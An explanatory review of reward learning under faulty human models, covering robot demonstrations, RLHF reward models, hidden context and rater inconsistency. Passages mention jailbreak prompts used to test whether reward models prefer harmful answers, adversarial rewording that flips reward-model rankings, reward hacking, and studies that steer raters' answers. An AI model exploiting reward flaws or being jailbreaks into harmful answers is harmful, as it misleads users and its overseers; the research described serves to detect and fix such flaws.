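A covering model can have more ambiguity than the true one. If the vulnerability in D exposes passwords, her rating of it doesn't show how she values vulnerabilities that corrupt files, which the more detailed model treats separately. To resolve this, she would have to notice one of those too, or the designers would have to assume that she values both kinds equally. Lang and Forré make a similar assumption in an example about a hand pressing a button, where the person doesn't care which way round the scene is. Their substitute model distinguishes the orientations but must reward them equally, or the ambiguity returns.

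To build covering models, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models. One model would represent what the AI actually did, and another what the evaluator thought it did. The second might be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier version that might share her blind spots. Lang and Forré haven't tested this and call it the most speculative part of their proposal, partly because a model that imitates people in its answers may not do so in its internal representations. If the second model represented a vulnerability that the evaluator had missed, the learner would wrongly take her good rating as a sign that she didn't mind it.

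## Can the AI find the faulty part by asking?

A learner that cannot tell whether an evaluator overlooked a vulnerability could point to the line of code and ask her to rate the code again. If her rating falls, she had probably missed the vulnerability the first time. Collecting more ratings without pointing it out would not have shown this, because she would have kept missing it. The question draws her attention to the vulnerability and is meant to leave her preferences unchanged.

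### Indifferent or inattentive?

Suppose the woman in the kitchen guides the robot's arm from the shelf to the table ten times to show it how to carry a cup. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies a lot. She may not care about the laptop. Or she may care, but have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. A human model with a single β has no room for the second explanation, since it makes her equally careful about everything. That is why Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. The probability of a path is then proportional to

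exp(β₁ × θ₁ × φ₁ + β₂ × θ₂ × φ₂ + ...),

where φ₁ is the path's score on the first feature, θ₁ is how much she cares about that feature, and β₁ is how much attention she pays to it.

The laptop affects this formula only through the product β × θ, which is 0 whether she is attentive but indifferent (β = 1, θ = 0) or cares but isn't attending (β = 0, θ = 2). The two explanations therefore agree on the probability of every path, so further demonstrations made in the same frame of mind cannot favour either.

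Now the robot tells her that it is unsure about the laptop and asks for four more demonstrations. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she can take a wide path around the laptop or a close one, that the wide path scores 1 higher on distance, and that the two are otherwise equally good. If the question makes her pay attention, it raises β to 1 and leaves θ alone:

| | Chance of a wide path before the question | Chance after it |
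|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (θ = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Cares, but was not attending (θ = 2) | 50% | 88% |

She takes the wide path all four times. An indifferent person would do that 6 per cent of the time, and an attentive person who cares about the laptop would do it 60 per cent of the time. Her choices therefore raise the odds that she cares by a factor of about 10, whereas the same choices before the question would not have changed the odds.

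Economists who run surveys face the same ambiguity. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) asked 404 health workers to choose between jobs that differed in six respects, including salary and training. Someone whose choices barely respond to training may have ignored that line of the description or may value training only a little, and standard models tend to count both as ignoring it. Arora and colleagues let the strength of people's tastes vary continuously, which separated the two cases without any new questions, and estimated that fewer people had ignored parts of the descriptions than standard models suggest. This method relies on assumptions about how tastes vary, mostly that they follow a bell curve. Asking the respondents would instead require an assumption about how people react to questions.

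### Naming the neglected feature

Merker and colleagues' robot chooses what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. For example, the distance between a cup and a laptop will vary less if the person is trying to keep them apart. The normal amount of variation differs between features, so the researchers first simulated demonstrators for each subset of features a person might attend to. The robot then finds which subset of neglected features would best explain the observed variation.

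Next it names those features to the person and collects new demonstrations. It assumes a low β on the neglected feature and a high β on the others for the old demonstrations, and the reverse for the new ones. It therefore learns about the laptop almost entirely from demonstrations made after it mentioned the laptop.

Scatter is an imperfect guide. If the woman misjudges the arm in the same way every time, her distances will be consistent and the robot will find no reason to ask. If she wants the arm kept well away only when the laptop is open, her distances will vary even though she cares and is paying attention.

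The researchers first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The features were distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that attended to whatever the robot named. The robot generally recovered the true reward function faster with this method than by asking about random features. When the demonstrator neglected height, there was little to correct, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

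Twelve people then guided a real arm carrying a mug. Before they gave three demonstrations, the robot either simply requested them, first showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale where the range from the worst to the best available path is 1:

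| What the robot did first | Average change |
|---|---|
| Only requested demonstrations | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < 0.001), though it was about 4 per cent of the scale. It depended on how the researchers analysed the data. They assumed that people had attended to the named feature, and weighted the data accordingly, only for demonstrations that followed an explanation. Without that weighting, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017, no better than the alternatives. When the researchers applied the same weighting to everybody's data, the differences between the three conditions were no longer significant.

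The question may therefore have helped mainly by giving the robot grounds for an assumption about the demonstrator. This is useful because a robot that hasn't directed anyone's attention can't know which β to raise. But the benefit is smaller than it looks from the headline figures, and the experiment doesn't establish that people who heard the explanation gave much better demonstrations.

Participants changed their demonstrations when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. Most reported concentrating on that feature, and they handled the others more loosely. After watching the robot's path instead, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn. But the robot's explanation was ambiguous. When it said it was uncertain about distance to a person, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others went as far away as they could.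 The average distance hardly changed, but the spread between participants was more than four times as large as when the robot had only requested demonstrations. A robot that pooled these demonstrations might have inferred from the spread that participants had neglected distance.

More fundamentally, the study did not test whether a question can distinguish indifference from inattention. The researchers told participants all four goals and repeated them before each condition, which was sensible for studying how people teach but left nobody free to be indifferent to the laptop. The explanation also always named the right feature, whereas a robot in use would sometimes name the wrong one.

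In the simulations, the demonstrator was indifferent only to some added objects: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A language model removed these from the list of features before the robot asked anything. The model was instructed to judge whether a typical human would consider each feature necessary for the task, and to answer no in unclear cases. If the bowl were the woman's grandmother's and she worried about it constantly, the robot would probably never ask about it. To fix part of this, Merker and colleagues suggest asking people whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting demonstrations of it, but the robot could still ask only about features the language model had kept.

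### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations means relying again on someone who has already had trouble giving them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two paths and asks which they prefer. Robots that learn this way often start with beliefs formed from earlier demonstrations. If the woman neglected the laptop in those demonstrations, the robot's beliefs about it are misleading, and it has to use its first few questions to correct them.

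The new method edits the robot's beliefs before the first question. It keeps what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features and erases what it learned about neglected ones, so that every weight for those is equally plausible. If a language model labels a feature irrelevant, the method pulls that feature's weight towards 0, and pulls harder the more consistently the model repeats the label over ten queries. The robot then asks about the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the two paths will usually differ in those.

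In simulations of two scenes, with one or two neglected features, editing the robot's beliefs earned on average 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard method after five comparisons, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, came after four comparisons in a scene where a robot carried a sharp utensil near a stove. The demonstrations had covered neither the utensil's distance from a bystander nor whether it pointed at that person. Editing does worse when the diagnosis is wrong. If the robot marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it erases a correct belief and has to learn it again.

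The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. It then interprets each answer with β set to 0 for every other feature, as if she had compared the paths on that feature alone. In simulation, the robot learned quickly at first, but with one neglected feature the results peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who looks only at distance from the laptop will keep choosing the more distant path, so the robot never learns from her answers how much tilt in the cup she would accept in exchange. It therefore gives the laptop too much weight relative to everything else.

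In a study with 12 participants, Merker and colleagues varied the editing and the explanation. Each participant answered ten comparisons in each of two tasks under every combination. Editing and explanation each significantly improved the learned reward function, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the comparisons easier to answer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance all of the features.

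These results are stronger than those of the first study, but the conditions were more favourable. A program supplied the initial demonstrations, so the researchers knew exactly which feature it had neglected, and they gave the robot that information. They again told participants what to want. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for the people who guided the arm in the earlier study. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

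### When the feature is not on the list

All of this assumes that the robot can represent what it is missing. In the original kitchen example, it has no feature for height, so it can't report uncertainty about height or deliberately offer two paths that differ in height. It needs the woman to supply the feature.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for "feature traces" when the estimated β for a push is too low. To give one, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For height, the woman would start with the cup high above the table and lower it steadily. The robot learns from the order of the positions, so she doesn't need to give exact measurements. A trace of 39 positions, the average in one of the paper's experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs. The robot trains a small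 neural network on these pairs, adds the new feature to those it already has, and goes back to the push it could not explain.

The alternative is to collect demonstrations of the whole task and have a network learn the features and weights together. Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods on a robot arm in three tasks, each with one unknown feature. In all three, the reward function learned with feature traces was closer to the true one, although the other method received more data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and the resulting reward functions were still better than those learned from expert demonstrations. In a later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught every feature from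 scratch, and the advantage was less clear when novices did the teaching.

Participants in the first study knew which feature to teach because the researchers had told them. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just corrected a robot should know what she was correcting. That is reasonable if she meant the correction. But β can also be low because she stumbled into the arm, and then the robot will ask her to teach it a feature she never had in mind. It would be treating the objective space as the faulty part without having checked. The robot could help avoid this by first asking whether she meant to push the arm, which takes only one sentence.

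People can also find it hard to say what a machine has missed. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked five people to choose from a list the concepts that mattered to a robot's task. None did better than chance. Two included extra concepts to be safe, and three left some out because they imagined only the scene in front of them. For example, when told to have the robot put an object on a blue pan, they chose colour and forgot that the target might not always be a pan.

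Their solution is to show people an imagined success to compare with the failure. Suppose a robot that has practised on ceramic mugs crashes while fetching a glass one. The user demonstrates the right movement once. The robot then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made its own behaviour match the demonstration, and finds that it would have succeeded with a ceramic mug. It shows the user this imagined success and asks whether the material should matter. In tests with 20 people, such examples made participants significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong. The method diagnoses the robot's failures, which is easier than diagnosing a person's feedback, because the robot can rerun itself on as many altered scenes as it needs but can't rerun a person.

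Language models can propose features with little help from people. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model the robot's preferred path and the person's demonstration, and asks which feature would most likely explain the difference. The model also writes code to measure that feature. If the new reward function still doesn't reproduce the demonstration, the process repeats. Nobody asks the person whether the proposed feature was the reason, so the model could explain a clumsy demonstration with a plausible concern that the person never had.

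*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system in which, unlike in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the person speaks first. The system edits its list of features after spoken or typed complaints. If someone tells it not to spill coffee on a laptop, it can add the laptop, widen the feature to cover all electronics, and drop an irrelevant bowl. Twelve participants rated it significantly better at understanding their intent than two simpler methods, though the researchers had again chosen the preferences. When the system widens a feature, it is guessing what the person wants from what people generally care about. According to the paper, the language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences, which are the ones a designer's list is most likely to lack.

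### Putting a concern into someone's head

The calculation with the four wide paths assumed that the question changed only the woman's attention. She might also take the wide path because she hears the robot's mention of a laptop as a hint to avoid it. If an indifferent person would do this 80 per cent of the time, the probability of four wide paths would be 41 per cent if she is indifferent and 60 per cent if she cares. The odds would shift by only 1.5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and her behaviour would be a much less severe test, in Mayo's sense, of whether she cares.

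The question could also change what she wants. Perhaps she had never thought about tea and keyboards, and now that she has, she wants the cup kept away. The robot should respect the new wish, but it would be wrong to conclude that she had wanted this all along and that her earlier demonstrations were careless.

A study of people gives some evidence of how much a prompt can do. Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022), in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences*, asked 960 farming households in Ethiopia to choose between livestock markets with different facilities. Halfway through the 12 choices, the interviewer said that some earlier respondents had not considered every facility and that the researchers expected people to consider them all. Afterwards, more respondents seemed to weigh all the facilities. The estimated preferences changed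 significantly, as did the amounts people would pay for two of the eight facilities, but the three most valued facilities stayed the same.

This looks more like reminding people of their priorities than giving them new ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Everybody heard the reminder at the same point, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the change. The reminder also wasn't neutral, because respondents who wanted to please the interviewer could tell from it which answers to give.

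In some tasks in Peng and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the robot's imagined success didn't fit the goal that the researchers had assigned, as when it reached a red object and the goal was a blue one. Participants had just received the goal, but they correctly rejected the robot's suggestion only 79 per cent of the time. Some of the failures may have been simple mistakes. People might defend their own goals more firmly than assigned ones, but they might also be less sure what their own goals are.

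Asking people directly what they attended to raises the same difficulty. *Mode and Frame Matter* compares survey groups that researchers recruited and interviewed in different ways. About 11 per cent of one group said they had ignored the cost of the options, against 24 per cent of another. Arora and colleagues also warn that people's reports of what they ignored may be biased.

Designers can make use of the effect of wording. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes attempts to make people's choices fit a human model chosen in advance. Training people to follow the model worked well. Changing only the question also moved answers towards the model, though the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. In effect, this approach repairs A by changing people's behaviour to match it. The aim is to do this without changing what people want,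 but checking that requires another way of finding out what they want.

A robot can at least test for suggestibility. It has no reason to think that the apple or the laptop matters more, so it could ask the woman about the apple in the same words it used for the laptop. If she steers wide of the laptop and ignores the apple, she is probably responding to the laptop itself. If she steers wide of both, she may be worried about the apple, but more likely she avoids whatever the robot mentions.

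## How does the problem arise when language models are trained on human preferences?

The kitchen robot can ask the same woman about the apple and then about the laptop, an option that developers of language models seldom have. They train on labels from many people, usually pool them without recording who gave which, and rarely show anyone the same answer twice. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any answer, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

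### From labels to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers often build a reward model. They take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a long one, the best fit scores the short answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. As in the economists' models, the choices determine only this difference, not the scores themselves.

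The objective space here is the set of all scoring functions that the network can represent, and the formula is the human model. It assumes that all raters share one scoring function r and depart from it at random, less often when the two responses' scores are far apart. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula and so makes the same assumptions about people.

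Suppose the reward model scores the short answer higher and a rater picks the long one. She may have slipped, which the formula allows for. She may like detail more than other raters do, in which case the human model's assumption of a shared r is wrong. The long answer may contain a dosage warning that matters to everyone but that the network can't represent, in which case the fault is in the objective space. Or she may have overlooked a mistake in the long answer, as evaluators with partial information often do.

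### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose 60 of 100 raters each gain 1 unit of benefit from getting a short answer instead of a long one, while the other 40 each lose 3 units because they need the detail. Every rater reliably picks the answer that is better for them. A reward model trained on this 60–40 split scores the short answer slightly higher. But the average effect of the short answer is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 units, so a language model that gives everyone the short answer makes people worse off on average.

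| What produced the 60–40 split | Average effect of the short answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.41, and 40 raters slipped | +0.41 |
| 60 raters gain 1 and 40 lose 1 | +0.2 |
| 60 raters gain 1 and 40 lose 3 | −0.6 |

More labels of the same kind would not help, because each label records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always rank answers by their average value to people.

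The labels would reflect the strength of people's preferences if each rater also chose noisily. With β = 1, someone who gains 1 picks the short answer 73 per cent of the time, and someone who loses 3 picks it 5 per cent. The short answer would then win 46 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model would score the long one higher. So which answer scores higher depends on how reliable individual raters are, which pooled labels don't show.

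### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, what she could see, which instructions she followed and any momentary lapse. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who needed to know about them.

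Hidden context is harmless when it adds random variation to the value of every answer independently and in the same way, because the reward model will generally still rank answers by their average value. Ordinary slips often have roughly this effect. The Pell Grant case is different because income affects the value of some answers much more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. When raters compare all pairs equally often, an answer's Borda count is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose there is also a padded answer, which repeats the long one at greater length. From best to worst, the 60 raters rank the answers short, long, padded, and the other 40 rank them long, padded, short.

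| | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now comes first, although the short one beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counting. By luck, the change here favours the answer with the higher average value. If the 40 raters lost 0.1 from the short answer instead of 3, they could still rank the three answers the same way, and the reward model would still put the long answer first.

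The 60 raters could also get their preferred result by lying. If they claimed to prefer padded to long, the averages would be 60 per cent for short, 50 for padded and 40 for long. A strange label may therefore be a tactic rather than a mistake or a sincere statement of what the rater wants.

### Detecting a mixture

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. From this they calculate r², the share of the variation in value that the answers account for. A low r² suggests that something other than the answers is influencing the labels.

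They tested the method on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, since r² was lowest for the combined labels. But 0.53 was the first version's result for the combined labels and the second version's result for harmlessness alone, so an r² is useful only when compared with others from the same version.

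The mixture also affected safety. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
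| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring judges an answer by the low end of its range of scores, so an answer that is very good by one standard and terrible by another scores low. When the researchers used the same model's average scores instead, the harmful answer scored higher 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than with the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

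Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. Two answers that divide people bitterly then look the same as two that nobody can tell apart. Giving each answer an average and a spread avoids this, but comparisons can't determine both, since doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every probability unchanged. (This doesn't affect r², which is a ratio.)

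Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two rough quality labels for each answer, which show whether it reaches a lower and a higher standard. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1 and an answer's values follow a bell curve. If the answer has an 84 per cent chance of reaching the lower standard and a 50 per cent chance of reaching the higher one, its average value must be 1 and its spread (standard deviation) must also be 1. They proved that two such standards are always enough under their model, and the method improved reward models on four datasets with divided raters. But they took the extra labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the labels may contain those models' errors about people. Even a correct spread doesn't show whether raters disagreed or were careless.

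### Careless raters and divided ones

One common way to model differences between raters is to give each rater their own β. In the example of the short and long answers, this model keeps a shared r that favours the short one and gives each of the 40 dissenters a negative β. It treats them as if they reliably chose the answer they thought was worse, like the anti-rational planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Liu and colleagues also describe personalised reward models, which instead let r differ between people. These would handle the 40 correctly, but could also mistake a careless rater's habits for values.

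Showing raters the same pair again can help, as it did with the laptop, because raters with stable but different values would nearly always repeat their choices, while careless raters would change theirs more often.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a large set of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which a person had rated exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to the absence of any real preference, such as one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classed 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. They attributed four to problems with the rating task and only one to a genuine but unsettled attitude. Because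 they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of the same request. Less consistent raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

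This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weaker evidence that the consistent ones were right, because someone who rates almost everything at 100 is also very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models. A consistency check also can't detect that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since each may apply their own meaning consistently.

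Defenders of the standard approach could try to accommodate all this with a richer noise model. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such models exist, but argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. They add that the inconsistency they found leans towards leniency, which ordinary noise models handle badly. A noise model could include a term for leniency, but somebody would still have to decide whether leniency is an error or a value.

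Other researchers have changed the question that raters answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge each answer separately as acceptable or not, so that they could accept several. For example, a rater might accept two dates of independence: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. On 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. A method that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded the others.

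Chance could produce that figure, so it is not strong evidence of legitimate disagreement. The raters accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues report that some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical points of view.

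*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats the remaining variation as real, for instance when two raters agree on which answer is good but one calls the other answer "normal" and the other calls it "bad". This is a reasonable way to clean data when one answer really is better. But disagreement of this kind doesn't change which answer ranks higher, whereas the 40 raters who wanted the long answer reverse the ranking.

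### Faults in the reward model

Conflicting labels can also cause a reward model to learn the wrong things about answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text formatting. If a later label contradicts such a model, the label may be correct.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes tests of four reward models for this kind of fault. The researchers took pairs of answers that a model had ranked correctly and edited them in ways meant to keep the same answer better. In one test, a language model reworded both answers until the reward model reversed its ranking. In another, the researchers added a note to the better answer warning that it might be harmful, and a note to the worse one calling it safe.

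They then looked inside the reward models for features that changed sharply in the altered pairs, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler components. On a harmlessness dataset, a classifier using these components distinguished reworded pairs that the model had misranked from ordinary pairs with 92 to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 to 56 per cent using the raw activity. A learned correction to the scores restored the right ranking in 81 to 100 per cent of cases with added notes, but in only 21 to 65 per cent of cases with rewording.

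Blaming the reward model for the results of these tests requires assuming that people's preferences would stay the same. That assumption is plausible for careful rewording, although the reactor example shows that some raters also change their answers with the wording. It is less plausible for the added notes, because a rater might reasonably think less of a correct answer that warns readers not to trust it.

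### What a preference is about

Researchers have sometimes traced a misfit to the human model. They did so in a simpler setting than chatbots, where people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The standard assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with lower regret, the one where the agent's behaviour is closer to the best it could have done.

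Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip.

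If nearly everyone prefers the path toward the destination, a learner that assumes partial return has to blame the rewards. It might decide, for example, that people like the squares along the way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner mistakes a measure of how good each decision was for the reward itself.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people playing a delivery game. They told the players what everything was worth in dollars, let them practise, and then asked them to compare clips. After removing players who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out preferences, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual choice) was 0.62 for partial return, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing. The partial return model therefore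 typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 54 per cent, and the regret model about 57 per cent.

The regret model's advantage was modest, but it carried over to the learned rewards. With small amounts of data, the regret model more often led to near-optimal driving, while with large amounts both models succeeded. The researchers had collected extra clips specifically to help the partial return model, so the comparison wasn't biased against it.

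Knox and colleagues could blame the human model because they had taught the players the rewards and so knew the objective. As with other tasks that have known rewards, the result may not carry over to people's own wishes. The result also matters less for many chatbot labels. They show that the two models agree when both clips start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, as is roughly the case when a rater compares two complete answers to one prompt. The models could differ in the middle of a conversation, where a clarifying question gives the user nothing yet but may lead to a much better answer.

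Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, make the opposite choice and blame the reward function. They start with a hand-written reward function, keep the Bradley–Terry model fixed, and correct the rewards where people's preferences contradict them. When a preference conflicts with the written function, their method tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour instead of raising that of the preferred one. The method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. In their experiments, however, a Bradley–Terry model generated the preferences, so the human model was correct by construction. They ask for comparisons of whole courses of behaviour partly to limit the harm when the human model is wrong.

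### Doubting the score as well as the rater

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject both the usual model of human choice, which treats mistakes as random noise, and the assumption that a single number can represent what someone wants. They argue that noise can't account for systematic errors such as framing effects, and that a list of known biases will leave out those nobody has discovered. They suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A learner could then expect more mistakes on hard questions and give more weight to choices that people had thought about for longer.

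Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. It does count against the idea that people work against their own wishes, but only because it adds an assumption about how people reason. It is therefore a form of charity and does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to scores because some options may not be comparable. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without thinking them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model her as judging the options by each of her values, then weighing those values against each other where she can, and then deciding.

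The best reply draws on their own concession that reward functions are useful because they are compact. Scores for each option can be used to predict choices between new pairs, whereas a complete list of someone's comparisons would be little help with a new choice. These predictions can also be wrong. If raters split evenly between answers A and B, and 90 per cent prefer an improved version of A to the original, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 90 per cent should also prefer the improved version to B.

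If the raters still split evenly, no set of scores fits their choices, and they may be unable to compare the two kinds of answer. But the same result would appear if half firmly preferred anything like A and the other half firmly preferred B. Asking the same people again would help distinguish these two explanations.

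## What should an AI do when it cannot tell which part is wrong?

An AI often has to act before people can clarify their feedback. In the kitchen example, the woman has just pushed the robot's arm down while it is holding a cup. If the robot wrongly attributes the push to clumsiness, it learns nothing and will carry the next cup too high as well. If it wrongly decides that its objectives were at fault, it lowers a cup she wanted left where it was, but she can see that mistake and correct it, provided the robot acts on her correction.

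Either mistake can also affect other tasks, because the robot will use its beliefs about her there too. How much it affects them depends on how strongly an error in the human model distorts the reward function the robot infers.

### When small errors stay small

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan prove a discouraging theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Suppose people choose from a continuous range of actions. Whatever human model the learner assumes, and whatever it has observed, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose objective is very far from the inferred one.

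In their example, someone picks a setting between 0 and 1. Her objective is a number θ, and she prefers low settings if θ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann model with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick from a tiny range of settings around 1. If that range is a trillionth wide, she still picks from it less than once in 3,000 choices, so the Boltzmann model describes her very well. But if the learner observes only one of those rare choices, it infers that θ is near 1 when θ is actually near 0.

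Hong and colleagues consider this contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the acts that the learner happened to see. They also proved a more hopeful result, which needs two assumptions. One is that a learner with a perfect human model would find a single best-fitting objective. The other is strong log-concavity: the logarithm of an act's probability, plotted against the numbers that define the objective, must curve downwards everywhere with at least some strength c. Roughly, an act that starts to lose its appeal as a weight grows cannot regain it as the weight grows further. Then

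average of (inferred objective − true objective)² ≤ (2 / c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she meets. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2.

Combined with the wrong human model, the true objective fits her behaviour worse than a perfect account would, by D per observation. With unlimited data, the learner picks the objective that fits best, so its choice can beat the true one by at most D. That choice is at the peak of the curve of fit against objective. If the curve bends with strength c, a true objective at distance x from the peak lies at least c × x² / 2 below it, so c × x² / 2 cannot exceed D.

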